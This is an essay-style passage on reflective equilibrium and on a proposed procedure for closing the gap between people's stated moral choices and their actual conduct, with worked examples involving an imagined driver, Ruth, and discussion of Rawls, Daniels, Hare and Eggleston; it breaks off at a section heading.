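# Revising one's moral intuitions toward consistency, and whether humans can reach reflective equilibrium

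## Moral intuitions, dispositions and reflective equilibrium

People often say they would do one thing in a moral situation and then do another. One proposed remedy is for people to change their dispositions until what they say and do agree, starting with the most likely and most important situations. Whether anyone could do this is partly a question for moral psychology, the study of how people judge and behave. It is also a question for moral philosophy, because a person who wants her conduct to match her moral views first needs those views to be consistent with one another. Philosophers' standard method for making them consistent is called reflective equilibrium.

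Suppose Ruth hears over dinner that somebody dented a friend's parked car and drove off. She feels at once that this was wrong. The next morning, rested and with nothing at stake, she still thinks so, and she sincerely tells the friend that she would have left a note. Months later, she scrapes a stranger's door in a supermarket car park. It is raining, she is late to collect her son, nobody has seen, and she drives away.

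Ruth's reaction at dinner was a moral intuition, an immediate sense that an act or principle is right or wrong, which a person does not reach by conscious inference. Her verdict in the morning was a considered judgement, a moral judgement that someone makes confidently, while calm and informed, and with no obvious source of distortion. Her remark about the note was a stated choice, which is what a person says about a described situation before it happens. A stated choice can be a moral judgement ("drivers ought to leave a note"), an intention ("I will leave one") or a prediction ("I would leave one"). Ruth may well be right that drivers ought to leave a note and wrong that she would leave one. Driving away was her actual choice, which is what a person does, or would do, when really in the situation.

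A disposition is a lasting tendency to respond to a kind of situation in a particular way. Ruth's choice on one wet evening is weak evidence of her disposition, since she might leave a note nine times out of ten. A mismatch between what she says she would do in this kind of situation and what she does is a gap. The proposal ranks gaps by how often the situation is likely to come up and how much is at stake.

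### How the method works

The best-known origin of the method is a question about what justifies the rules of logical inference. A particular deduction is valid because it follows the rules. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture that appeared in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman thought the rules themselves are valid because they fit the inferences people actually make and accept. Earlier philosophers had tried to justify the rules by self-evident axioms or by something in the nature of the mind. On Goodman's account, people amend a rule if it produces an inference they will not accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they will not amend. He admitted that this is circular but called the circle a virtuous one. He thought the same held for induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

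If people reason badly, why should a rule's fit with their practice justify it? Norman Daniels's earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* gives the example of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. Goodman would have to answer that we correct practice to fit rules as well as rules to fit practice. He compares this to how we treat definitions: people accept a definition of "fish" that excludes whales, against ordinary usage, because it is more useful. The utilitarian Richard Brandt raised a similar worry in ethics, objecting that making a set of beliefs coherent cannot justify them if none was credible to begin with.

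John Rawls, the American political philosopher, had described a similar procedure for ethics a few years before Goodman's book, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). The name came later. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a book that first appeared in 1971, used "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which principles and considered judgements coincide after adjustments on both sides, and credited Goodman with the parallel in logic. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, reduces the method to a recipe, roughly as follows:

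1. Start with the moral judgements one already has, about particular cases and about general matters.
2. Filter out those that one made in conditions that invite error. The rest are considered judgements.
3. Propose principles that would yield these judgements if somebody applied them with care.
4. Where a judgement and a principle conflict, revise one or the other.
5. Repeat until no conflict remains.

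In step 2, Rawls would discard judgements that a person makes with hesitation, while upset or frightened, or when she stands to gain from one answer. She should have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. His 1951 paper was stricter and listed seven conditions. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the verdict and have no personal stake in it. She must have looked into the facts and heard all sides, and she must feel certain. Other competent judges must decide similar cases in the same way. The case must be a real conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one, and preferably one likely to arise in ordinary life.

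The last condition is that the judgement be "intuitive", by which Rawls meant only that the judge does not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles. The judge may still inquire at length first, or use a common-sense rule such as keeping promises. The condition is needed because a judgement derived from a principle cannot count as evidence for that principle. "Intuitive" in this sense covers more than immediate reactions like Ruth's at dinner. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, the encyclopedia's current entry, notes that critics often use "intuition" and "considered judgement" interchangeably, although considered judgements may rest on inference.

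Not everyone accepts the filters. According to the Harvard handout, people may recognise gross wrongs better when morally outraged than when calm. Knight objected to the confidence requirement in an earlier paper, *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*. Suppose two principles give different verdicts on ten cases. A person leans weakly towards the first principle's verdict in nine and is completely sure of the second's in the other. The filter discards the nine weak judgements, so the second principle wins on the strength of a single case. Knight would include the weak judgements and use reflection to decide which to retain. This seems right, because a person's doubtful views are often the ones that most need reflection.

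Step 4 is the vague one. Agreement has to mean more than the absence of contradiction, since some of the beliefs should also support or explain others. But Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, finds no accepted account of what coherence is, and little guidance on which side should give way in a conflict beyond the thought that it depends on how strongly one holds the judgement and how much the principle explains. (Formal models of the method try to make both points exact.)

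A worked case shows how much is left to the person. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, follow an imaginary inquirer, Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She begins with six convictions:

- hard work deserves a reward;
- taxes should provide a good life for everyone;
- it should not matter who your parents are;
- respect for people means leaving their economic choices alone unless they choose to harm others;
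- nobody should suffer poverty when there is enough to go round;
- the American economic system is unjust.

She filters out the last of these because she suspects that it comes from envy or from not understanding how the economy works.

She then considers two principles. The first, broadly utilitarian, would maximise total well-being in the long run by redistributing resources from the rich to the poor. The second, broadly Rawlsian, would give everyone fair access to social advantage and let people keep what they deserve under rules that most benefit the worst off. Both explain her views on parentage and poverty. The utilitarian principle also explains her view on taxes, given her belief that the poor gain more from a transfer than the rich lose, but it clashes with her views about rewarding work and leaving people's choices alone. The Rawlsian principle fits those two views better, but it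 guarantees only a good start in life, and she had wanted taxes to secure a good life.

Oona also believes that determinism is true and that it rules out moral responsibility, which would mean that nobody deserves anything. She could make her views coherent by dropping her two convictions about work and choice and adopting the utilitarian principle. But she is surer of her ethics than of her metaphysics, and she comes across an argument that people can be entitled to what they have without deserving it. So she rewrites the Rawlsian principle in terms of entitlement and revises her judgements too. She now thinks that hard work entitles a person to a reward and that taxes should pay for education and healthcare. She also thinks that the state may interfere with economic choices when the resulting inequality undermines fair opportunity, and that poverty is acceptable if it follows from a person's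 free choices. In a second round, she might test that last judgement against the case of someone who is destitute at sixty because of a choice made at eighteen.

If Oona had stopped at judgements and principles, she would have been looking for a narrow reflective equilibrium, which fits principles to the views a person already has and smooths out small irregularities. In an example from Daniels, many people start out thinking that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race, so treating the old differently need not leave some people worse off than others if the policy runs over whole lifetimes. They may then accept age rationing in some conditions. A wide reflective equilibrium exposes the whole set of views to rival moral theories and the arguments for them. Rawls expected that this might radically change a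 person's sense of justice, and he thought that only the wide kind mattered for moral philosophy.

Daniels recast wide reflective equilibrium as coherence among three sets of beliefs: considered moral judgements, moral principles, and relevant philosophical or scientific background theories. A theory of personal identity, for example, can affect which principles seem plausible. If the boundary between one person and another is metaphysically shallow, as Derek Parfit argued, then a benefit to one person may compensate for a harm to another, much as a later benefit compensates the same person for present pain. This would make utilitarian principles more plausible. Daniels added that the background theories must draw some of their support from judgements other than those that support the principles, since otherwise they would add no new evidence for the principles.

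Daniels's version of reflective equilibrium is now the standard one, though it may not be what Rawls had in mind. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* contrasts Daniels's deliberately non-psychological account with Rawls's own, which was partly psychological. Daniels's version is also extremely broad, because the theories that bear on ethics depend on other theories, which depend on others in turn. One criticism in the Harvard handout is that it therefore brings in the rest of philosophy.

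### Coherent beliefs and matching conduct

Everything so far concerns consistency among a person's beliefs. The proposal also calls for consistency between beliefs and actions, and a person can have either kind without the other. Oona can finish her round, hold that taxes should pay for schools and hospitals, and still pay her builder in cash so that neither of them declares it. Her beliefs are in equilibrium, but there is a gap between them and her actions. A man says that he would report a stranger for padding his expenses but would not report a friend, and he does exactly that when both occasions arise. He has no gap between what he says he would do and what he does, but his beliefs are inconsistent because he also maintains that rules should apply to everyone alike.

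Rawls knew that he was leaving conduct aside. In his 1951 paper he says that he is not concerned with how to make the method psychologically effective in settling disputes. *A Theory of Justice* makes the modest assumption that people ordinarily have some desire to act on their judgements of justice, and Ruth has such a desire. Conduct enters that theory indirectly, because Rawls wanted principles that people brought up under them could keep to over time. But this tests what people in general can sustain, so a principle could pass even if a particular person who believed it ignored it every week.

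Whether reflective equilibrium requires a person to address a gap between her stated choice and her behavior depends on whether the stated choice is a prediction or a moral judgment. Suppose Ruth admits to herself that, in situations like the one in the car park, she tends to drive off. Her prediction "I would leave a note" then conflicts with her belief about what she tends to do, and a wide equilibrium has to remove that conflict. The judgment "I ought to leave a note" creates no such conflict, because a person can consistently believe that she ought to do something and that she does not do it. The method would leave both beliefs in place, and Ruth could keep driving off.

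The filters widen the distance between people's judgements and their conduct. They discard judgements that people make when they are frightened or have something to lose, as Ruth was when she had to act. So the method refines what people think in favourable conditions, although their conduct has to hold up under fear and pressure. The 1951 ban on hypothetical cases would exclude most stated choices too, but Rawls's later list of filters leaves it out.

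### Three standards of feasibility

Whether humans can reach reflective equilibrium depends on how strictly it is defined. The weakest standard requires only local repair, in which a person removes one conflict she has noticed without checking the rest of her views. For example, she might condemn all rationing by age, then notice that she would give a scarce kidney to a child before an eighty-year-old. Dropping one of the two views would be a local repair.

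A person is in provisional equilibrium when all the views she now holds cohere, though new arguments may change them. Conflicts she has not noticed count against her, because otherwise, as noted in the Harvard handout, people could reach equilibrium by being lazy or bad at logic. Final equilibrium is coherence that would survive every relevant argument and piece of information.

Philosophers usually mean the provisional kind of reflective equilibrium. Rawls calls his equilibrium "not necessarily stable" and says that further reflection may upset it, and Daniels says much the same. On LessWrong, a discussion forum about human rationality, many writers use the term for the final kind, so two people can disagree about whether reflective equilibrium is possible while talking about different things. In a 1974 lecture, though, Rawls himself came very close to describing the final kind. He took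 the wide method "to the limit", where it seeks the moral conception that would survive rational consideration of all feasible conceptions and all reasonable arguments for them.

Rawls doubted that anyone could reach reflective equilibrium. He was not sure that the idea of all possible moral conceptions and all relevant arguments is even well defined, and if it is, nobody can examine each of them. A person can at most study the conceptions from the philosophical tradition and any others that occur to her. Knight calls the wide method in its pure form "impossibly demanding", and Cath treats equilibrium as an ideal that people may never attain, so the method is one to keep returning to. Rawls also asked whether the ideal state exists, whether there is only one, and whether a person could reach it even then, since her starting judgements or the course of her reflection might affect where she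 ends up. He thought it useless to speculate about the answers.

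## The proposal as a procedure

The proposal seems to owe little to Rawls. It grew out of arguments on LessWrong in 2009 and 2010, mostly in comments about invented dilemmas, and nobody there worked it out in detail.

### Where the idea came from

*So you say you're an altruist*, a LessWrong post from early 2009, links to the text of a speech. The speaker first asks the audience to imagine that a king has picked ten people at random and will kill them. He asks whether they are 50% confident that they would die to save the ten, or 95% confident, and whether they would go to jail for twenty years or live in poverty permanently. He then turns to people starving in poor countries and argues that anyone who would accept poverty to save ten lives can do it now by giving away everything above a subsistence income.

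One reader imagined sitting in that audience and trying to answer honestly. The reader couldn't settle the 50% question in time, but found the 95% question easy because the reader was clearly not that sure. The reader raised a hand at twenty years in jail and immediately regretted it, since that was nearly as long as the reader had been alive, so a sincere stated choice may last only a few seconds. Another reader thought that most people would die to save the ten if no one else could, but that nobody would volunteer if the king made the same offer to a crowded marketplace.

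In May 2009 a LessWrong discussion took up a similar case. A king will kill ten people unless an eleventh man dies in their place, and the eleventh man chooses to live. One commenter thought that the man does nothing wrong, but that most people would say he does, even though most would also save themselves. The commenter admitted that both claims about most people were only impressions. The second conflicts with the earlier reader's guess that most people would die for the ten.

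If those impressions are right, what people say conflicts with what they do, and the defender saw two possible explanations. One is that dying for the ten is right, but most people are too weak to do it. The other, which the defender leaned towards, is that dying for the ten is not morally better, and people praise it because praising sacrifice in an imaginary case is an easy way to look generous.

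A critic replied that people can call an act wrong without predicting that they will avoid it. Someone who says "saving myself would be wrong, but I might well do it, because I'm selfish or weak" has no conflict to resolve. She also isn't showing off her generosity, since she has just admitted that she may be selfish or weak. People would have a conflict if they changed their verdict from "wrong" to "permissible" once they faced the choice. But cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs, would explain that change at least as well as the idea that they had said "wrong" only to seem generous when nothing was at stake.

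The defender accepted the distinction but still held that a wide gap points to a flaw in the moral framework. On this view, morality is a set of restrictions that people accept because each expects to do better if everyone follows them. Such an arrangement is stable only if people can plausibly commit to its demands, and a rule that nearly everyone endorses but hardly anyone would follow fails that test.

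The critic seems right about the logic. The defender's answer persuades only someone who already sees morality as a bargain for mutual benefit, though other views also have reason to care about what people can manage. Someone in the same thread pointed out that utilitarianism would not recommend a scheme that people cannot put into practice, because such a scheme does not maximise welfare.

The suggestion that people should change themselves appears in a LessWrong thread from late 2010 about people who refuse to answer moral dilemmas. One commenter liked to ask friends to imagine a mother hiding from soldiers with the rest of her village. Her baby starts to cry, and unless she smothers it, the soldiers will find and kill everyone. Almost all the friends replied that they should kill the baby but did not think they could. Another commenter found this sensible, because what I would do and what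 I should do are different questions. This commenter thought it would probably be good to modify oneself until the two answers were "as consistent as possible in the largest subset of scenarios", though it would not be easy. In reply, someone suggested weighting each scenario by its likelihood and by "the severities of the likely consequences of behaving inconsistently" in it.

The original proposal has no formula or list of steps, so any exact version is a reconstruction. It also has a loophole. A person gives both answers in advance, so she could make them agree by persuading herself that she would behave well. The reply closes the loophole by mentioning behaviour. A reconstruction should do the same by comparing what a person says with what she would really do.

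### The steps

1. List the kinds of situation one expects to meet over a fixed period, such as a year.
2. For each kind, record one's stated choice.
3. Estimate how often one would actually choose differently.
4. Weight each mismatch by how often the situation will come up and how much is at stake.
5. Change a disposition, starting where the weighted mismatch is largest.
6. Check the whole list again, because one change may affect other situations.

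The descriptions in step 1 need to include whatever affects conduct. If the reader was right about the king's marketplace, then "ten people will die unless I take their place" covers two situations, one in which a person is alone and one in which she is in a crowd. She might behave well in one and badly in the other.

In step 2, people may not give straight answers. Several commenters in the 2010 thread defended refusing to answer dilemmas in which every option is bad, arguing that opponents use the answers to trap people. One said he would respond by asking whether the questioner wanted to know what he would do or what was right. Another warned that even this question could sound like an admission of routinely breaking one's own moral code. Ruth, the driver who scraped a stranger's door and left, could avoid some of this pressure by writing her answers in private, though she would still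 have to resist flattering herself.

Step 3 requires a forecast, but it is easy to make a decision instead. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a philosophy paper, distinguishes them by the reasons relevant to each. Evidence bears on whether I will do something, while deciding what to do requires a different sort of reason. In the paper's example, a person who thinks she is going to lose can ask whether she will, just as she might ask about anybody else. If she settles the question on the evidence, her answer is an ordinary belief about herself. So when Ruth estimates how often she would leave a note, she should use the kind of evidence she would use for a stranger: what she did last time, how often she is in a hurry, and what other drivers do. Her resolution to do better next time is weak evidence unless she has a record of keeping her resolutions.

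### A worked example

A simple formula for the weighted gap is:

**G = Σ n · s · q**

Here n is the number of times a person expects to meet a kind of situation during the period. The severity, s, is how much is morally at stake if she makes the wrong choice. The chance that her actual choice will differ from her stated one is q. She multiplies the three numbers for each kind of situation and adds up the results (Σ).

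Suppose Ruth plans for one year and sets the severity of breaking a small promise at 1. She makes about one such promise a week and breaks three in ten. She expects to learn of a colleague's misconduct about once every two years, and would keep quiet six times in ten. She thinks keeping quiet would be forty times as bad as breaking a small promise. She has also said she would run into a burning building to save someone. She is very unlikely to face that choice, and if she did, she would almost certainly stay outside.

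| Situation | n | s | q | n · s · q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a small promise | 50 | 1 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Reporting a colleague's misconduct | 0.5 | 40 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Entering a burning building | 0.001 | 1000 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Her total is 27.9. The fire has by far the highest stakes and the highest chance of a mismatch, yet it makes up about 3% of the total. Promises make up more than half, although each one matters little.

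Ruth can see from these figures where her gaps are largest, but not where an hour of work would do the most good. Suppose keeping a diary of her promises would take forty hours over the year and cut her failures from three in ten to one in ten. She could also spend eight hours learning how her employer handles complaints and rehearsing what to say, which would cut her chance of keeping quiet from 0.6 to 0.3. A twenty-hour rescue course would lower her chance of staying outside the burning building from 0.9 to 0.6.

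| Change | Reduction in G | Hours | Reduction per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary of promises | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Preparing to report | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Rescue course | 0.3 | 20 | 0.015 |

Reporting now comes first, although its gap is smaller than the one for promises. A change that takes very little time can also move up the order. If an hour's talk with a firefighter helped Ruth as much as the course, it would remove 0.3 per hour and rank above the diary.

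Ranking by reduction per hour is not always best, however. Suppose Ruth has only forty hours, and a half-finished change achieves nothing. If she starts with reporting, she has 32 hours left, which is enough for the rescue course but not for the diary, and her total falls by 6.3. If she spends all forty hours on the diary, it falls by 10. Computer scientists call this kind of choice a knapsack problem. But if part of the work on the diary brings part of the benefit, she should start with reporting, since eight hours on that and 32 on the diary would reduce her total by 14. The hours are also guesses, and people may be worse at guessing how hard it is to change than how often they fail.

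### Lower scores without better conduct

Ruth could deal with her promises much more quickly by deciding that a small promise binds her only when it is convenient to keep. She would still break three in ten, but she would now say beforehand that she would break them, so q would fall to zero and 15 points would disappear. G falls to zero whenever her conduct and standards match, even if she gets there by lowering her standards. Counting effort makes this worse, because if the change of mind takes an hour, it removes 15 points per hour, twenty times as many as preparing to report. A person who followed the ranking strictly would therefore begin by lowering her standards.

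Some standards should be lowered, so the simple fix of forbidding any change to the stated choices once the list is complete would sometimes be wrong. The defender of the eleventh man thought people were mistaken to call the man immoral and wanted them to stop. If the defender was right, a rule against revision would preserve their mistake. Ruth needs a moral argument to tell which side of a gap to change, and calculating G cannot provide one.

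*Self-modification, morality, and drugs*, another LessWrong post, asks whether people's willingness to change what they care about is a good guide to what matters morally. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Someone with a pollen allergy has to care about pollen, or she will sneeze too often to finish a thought, but a pill that let her stop caring would be no moral loss. This test might help Ruth, who could ask whether she would take a pill that stopped her from caring about small promises.

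But people are most willing to drop the duties they find burdensome, which are also the ones they tend to neglect. A cruel man might happily take a pill that stopped him from caring about cruelty. The Gandhi example assumes a person whose conscious conclusions already agree with his moral impulses, whereas Ruth is working through the list because hers conflict. Her reluctance to take the pill would be a good reason to keep the standard, but she would have a poor reason to drop it if all she had to go on was her willingness to take the pill.

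A lower standard may sometimes improve conduct as well. One commenter under *So you say you're an altruist* feared that if people cannot feel good about themselves without giving away all their disposable income, many will not bother at all, and noted that long-lived religions tend to ask for about 10%. Suppose somebody gives nothing because he believes he should give away everything he can spare, but would give 10% if he believed that was enough. Lowering his standard to 10% would improve his conduct and close the gap between the two. Whether many people are like this is a guess about human psychology.

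Ruth can also lower her score by avoiding situations, which reduces n. She can't break promises if she stops making them, and she won't learn that a colleague has padded his expenses if she stays away from the accounts. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) gives a more sympathetic example of avoidance. It would be nice to ring your mother on Mother's Day, but only if you will be kind to her, and your conversations usually go badly. The paper describes a responsibility of self-management, under which flawed people should try to foresee how they are likely to behave badly and take steps to prevent it or limit the damage, even if a better person would not need those steps.

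Not ringing may well be better than ringing and being cruel, but it is worse than ringing and being kind. Not ringing and ringing kindly both add nothing to G, because the weighted gap measures mismatches and not the good a person fails to do by avoiding people. Anyone who uses it should therefore note, each time G falls, whether the cause was better conduct, a changed standard or fewer encounters.

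### Severity and the grouping of situations

Ruth's severities come from her moral views. She rated keeping quiet about misconduct forty times as bad as breaking a small promise. If she had said sixty, reporting would score 18 and overtake promises even before she counted the effort. The two scores are equal at fifty, and probably no one could tell by introspection whether their own figure should be forty or fifty. The fire's rank is much less sensitive to her estimate, since its severity would have to rise from 1,000 to nearly 17,000 for its score to match that of promises.

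Two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about severity. Someone who defends the eleventh man would rate the severity of his staying alive at zero, because they don't think it is wrong. Someone who thinks he ought to die for the ten would rate it very high. The 2010 wording refers to the severity of consequences, which suits a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results. A person who thinks breaking a promise is wrong even when it harms nobody would need another measure. Either way, Ruth has to rely on some of her moral views to decide which others to examine first. If the views she relies on are mistaken, the procedure will give her the wrong priorities, so she has good reason to check those views before she trusts the ranking.

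The ranking also depends on how she groups situations. Suppose she splits her promises into five kinds, to her son, her friends, her neighbours, her colleagues and her relatives, and each kind scores 3. The total is the same as before, but reporting, at 12, now ranks first. A good grouping would put together the situations that one change in her would affect. The five kinds belong together if one disposition, such as forgetfulness, lies behind them all, but not if she breaks promises to neighbours because she dislikes them and promises to her son because she is tired. To group situations this way, she has to know why she fails.

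Grouping can change the total as well. The figure of 15 for promises is based on every promise being equally serious. Suppose instead that 45 of the 50 are trivial, with a severity of 0.5, and five are serious, with a severity of 5.5. The average is still 1, and Ruth still breaks fifteen. If all fifteen are trivial, her true score is 7.5. If she breaks the five serious ones and ten of the others, it is 32.5. Using the average would give 15 in both cases, even though she breaks only trivial promises in the first and every serious one in the second.

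### Judgement, intention or prediction

A reader commenting on *So you say you're an altruist* accepted the argument for giving away everything one can spare. The reader doubted that this was possible in practice and settled on about 50% as a compromise with human weakness, adding that it remained to be seen how much of this would happen once there was an income to give from. The reader therefore judged that one should give everything spare, intended to give half, and declined to predict the actual amount. If the reader ends up giving a tenth, the gift will fall short of the judgement by nine tenths of the spare income and of the intention by four tenths, but it won't contradict any prediction.

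The same thing happens to G. Suppose half the colleagues whose misconduct Ruth discovers are her friends. She never reports a friend and reports the others eight times in ten, so overall she reports four times in ten, as in the original example. Her conduct is the same in every row below, and the entries for promises and the fire stay as they were.

| Reading | Ruth's stated choice | Mismatch | Gap for reporting | Total G |
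|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | "I ought to report anyone" | 0.6 | 12 | 27.9 |
| Intention | "I will report anyone but a friend" | 0.1 | 2 | 17.9 |
| Prediction | "I would report about four times in ten" | 0 | 0 | 15.9 |

The intention scores well because it already allows for her loyalty to friends. In the prediction row, the mismatch is the difference between the rate she forecasts and her real rate, because a single act cannot match or contradict "four times in ten". If she had predicted flatly that she would report, the gap would be 12 again. A gap would also reappear if she made separate forecasts of four in ten for friends and non-friends. Her forecast would be forty percentage points too high for friends and forty too low for the rest, and reporting would score 8.

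In another LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that if a person fails to do something when no outside force restrains her, she did not want to do it. On that view, Ruth never intended to report anybody she let off. An opponent gave the examples of a smoker who says he wants to quit and a jogger who is happy to jog. If someone forced both to stop for a long time, the smoker would eventually lose the urge and be grateful, while the jogger would stay resentful and go back to jogging. If so, the smoker's wish to quit was real even while he smoked. The two commenters eventually agreed that both kinds of case exist but disagreed about how common each is. Ruth could ask herself whether, if somebody had made her report a colleague, she would be glad a year later.

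The prediction is the least useful of the three for this purpose. Someone who correctly predicts that she will behave badly shows no gap between prediction and conduct, and this helps only the people who now know not to rely on her. The proposal needs predictions to estimate q, but it should measure conduct against judgements, or against intentions that the person would still defend on reflection. The judgement also has to be exact. If Ruth thinks that entering a burning building would be admirable but that nobody has a duty to do it, staying outside does not contradict her judgement, and the 0.9 is left out of the total. If she had assured her family that she would go in, she was wrong about herself, but she did not break her own moral rule.

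## Which scenarios count, and for how much

The burning building got only 0.9 of the 27.9 points on Ruth's list, mainly because she will probably never have to decide whether to enter one. Moral philosophers, however, often test moral views on cases that hardly anyone will face. R. M. Hare, a British utilitarian, thought it was a mistake to use such cases to decide which principles people should live by.

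Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, thought people should choose moral principles by weighing how much good or harm a principle does in each kind of case against how likely the case is. He reasoned the same way about people who refuse to wear seat belts because a belt makes a few crashes worse, for instance by holding an unconscious driver inside a burning car. If belts lower the risk of injury in 95% of severe crashes and raise it in 5%, he answered, anyone who wants to avoid injury should wear one.

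Whether people should wear belts depends on how much harm belts do or prevent, as well as on the percentages. If belts did more than nineteen times as much harm in the average crash where they hurt people as they prevented in the average crash where they helped, people would be better off without them. So Hare's rule gives less weight to unlikely cases, as Ruth's list does, but still counts them.

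### Hare's two levels

Hare built this into a theory of two levels of moral thinking, set out in full in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles such as "keep your promises", which they learn from their upbringing and back with strong feelings. The principles have to be simple because people could not learn very complicated ones, and because a useful principle must cover many situations that are only roughly alike. Hare compares a person without such principles to a driver who has to work out at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. People who calculate on the spot also tend to cheat, because someone in trouble easily persuades himself that a lie will help him a lot and harm others little.

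At the critical level, a person sets her moral intuitions aside. Suppose Hare has promised his children a picnic, but an old friend from Australia turns up for one afternoon and wants a tour of the Oxford colleges. Hare thought that the logic of the word "ought" commits anyone who says "I ought to take my friend round" to saying the same about every exactly similar situation, including imaginary ones in which the speaker is one of the children. He concluded that people can accept only the judgement that does best overall for everyone involved. Critical thinking therefore gives the same answers as act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Many philosophers doubted that so much could follow from the logic of moral words, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*.

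Hare imagined two extreme characters. The archangel knows everything, has no human weaknesses and reasons instantly, so he needs no intuitions. The prole, named after the proles in Orwell's *1984*, cannot think critically and has to take his principles from other people. Everyone is partly like both. Hare held that the right act is the one the archangel would choose, but that people can't reliably work out which act that is under pressure. He thought they should use critical thinking, when they have time for it, to pick the intuitive principles whose acceptance will bring their actions closest to the archangel's.

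Accepting a principle is different from following it correctly. A principle that permits adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway might do more good than a flat ban, if everyone applied it honestly. But a Don Juan who accepts it will convince himself that many marriages are breaking up when they aren't. Likewise, perhaps Ruth should break a promise when something more important comes up, but she may do better with a stricter rule if nearly everything seems more important to her at the time.

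Hare accepted that a principle suited to likely cases will give the wrong answer in some unlikely ones. He imagined smuggling a woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lying to the guards about what was in the trunk. He would be sure that he ought to lie but would still feel guilty, and he thought he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt, because an aversion to lying serves people well nearly everywhere else. He reasoned the same way about a stock objection to utilitarianism, in which a sheriff can do the most good by hanging an innocent man and knows that nobody will find out. Hare thought decent people recoil from this because their upbringing has prepared them for ordinary life, so he did not count their reaction as evidence against the theory.

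Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie doubted that anyone could think at both levels. Williams argued that if I see lying as wrong, I can't also see my aversion to lying as merely a means to good results. Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactics, victory and the general principles of war at the same time. But a commander will readily drop a principle of war once it stops serving victory, and Hare wanted people to hold moral principles more firmly than that. In practice, if Ruth knows that her rule about leaving notes is only a device that usually works, she may decide, in the rain with nobody watching, that this is an exception. Hare had no general answer to when people should trust themselves to make exceptions. He thought it depended on how well they knew their own powers and weaknesses.

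### Expected value

Rule consequentialists apply a similar test to the rules of a whole society. They hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the set of rules with the greatest expected good. They calculate expected good by multiplying the value of each possible outcome of a set of rules by its probability and adding up the results. They use the probabilities that the evidence justifies, even if somebody strongly believes otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), these calculations are often impressionistic. If two sets have equal expected good, rule consequentialists choose the one closer to conventional morality, because social change tends to have unexpected effects and most of them seem to be bad.

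The effort of teaching the rules matters too. In the entry's example, a demanding code would do 5 units more good than a simple one once people had accepted it. But getting people to accept the demanding code takes away 7 units, compared with 1 for the simple code, so the simple code does 1 unit more good overall.

Ruth counted hours for much the same reason, but she starts from the habits she already has, whereas the entry recommends imagining that the pupils are children with no moral code yet. Otherwise, a sexist society could count the difficulty of giving up its sexist rules as a reason to keep them. Ruth's habits will take time to change whether or not they are worth keeping, so she should count the effort when deciding what to work on first, but not when deciding which standard is right.

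Hare thought that breaking a good rule could be right in an unusual case, while rule consequentialists think an act is wrong if the best rules forbid it. But both would judge a disposition by how much good it does, and the weighted gap does not measure that.

### Approving of an intuition without agreeing with it

Hare did not think a moral theory had to fit people's intuitions. In *Essays on bioethics*, Hare (1999) held that people arguing about abortion should ask what their intuitions ought to be, and that appealing to the ones they happen to have is futile. Reflective equilibrium, by contrast, counts a theory's conflict with considered judgements against it. In *Practical Equilibrium*, Eggleston (2010) proposed a position between the two.

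Under practical equilibrium, a theory can be in harmony with a person's intuition in either of two ways. It can imply that the intuition is true, as in reflective equilibrium, or that it is morally good for her to have the intuition. Harmony is necessary but not sufficient, because she also needs independent reasons to find the theory convincing.

The two methods differ on the intuition that punishing an innocent person is never right. Act utilitarianism implies that such punishment is sometimes right, because it would sometimes do the most good. In reflective equilibrium this conflict counts against utilitarianism. Eggleston also asks whether it is good, by utilitarian standards, that people have the intuition. It very probably is, because if people thought that punishing the innocent was occasionally justified, they would fear for themselves and their families, and officials would see exceptions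 where there were none. Society forgoes some benefit in the few cases where the punishment would have done good, but it gains much more from the security. So by utilitarian standards it is good that people have an intuition that utilitarianism implies is false, and the conflict need not count against the theory. This argument depends on such cases being rare. If punishing the innocent often did a lot of good, utilitarians would have to want people to feel differently.

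Other theories can pass in the same way. Eggleston imagines Sam, who accepts the philosopher Frances Kamm's intricate principles, one of which takes more than 300 words to state. Sam adds a duty to cultivate whichever intuitions will minimise the total seriousness of one's own wrongdoing. Most people would go badly wrong if they tried to apply a 300-word principle in daily life, so Sam wants them to keep their simpler intuitions, even though these are sometimes mistaken. His duty is very close to minimising the weighted gap, except that Sam would measure Ruth's conduct against the correct principles, while she measures it against what she says she ought to do.

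Practical equilibrium may look too easy to reach. Any theory could be made to approve of all our intuitions by adding a clause that says it is good for people to have whatever intuitions they have. Eggleston could reply that nobody has an independent reason to believe such a clause. This seems right, but it means that the case for a theory has to rest mostly on independent reasons.

The method also lets a person keep inconsistent beliefs. She can believe that punishing the innocent is never right and also accept a theory on which it sometimes is. Eggleston points out that she had this conflict before she used his method, and he lets her decide which belief to act on. This is awkward for someone who wants her stated and actual choices to match. She might follow the theory and say that the sheriff ought to hang an innocent man, though she could never do it in his place. But this mismatch would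 count for almost nothing, since she is very unlikely to be in his place.

### Cases that nobody will meet

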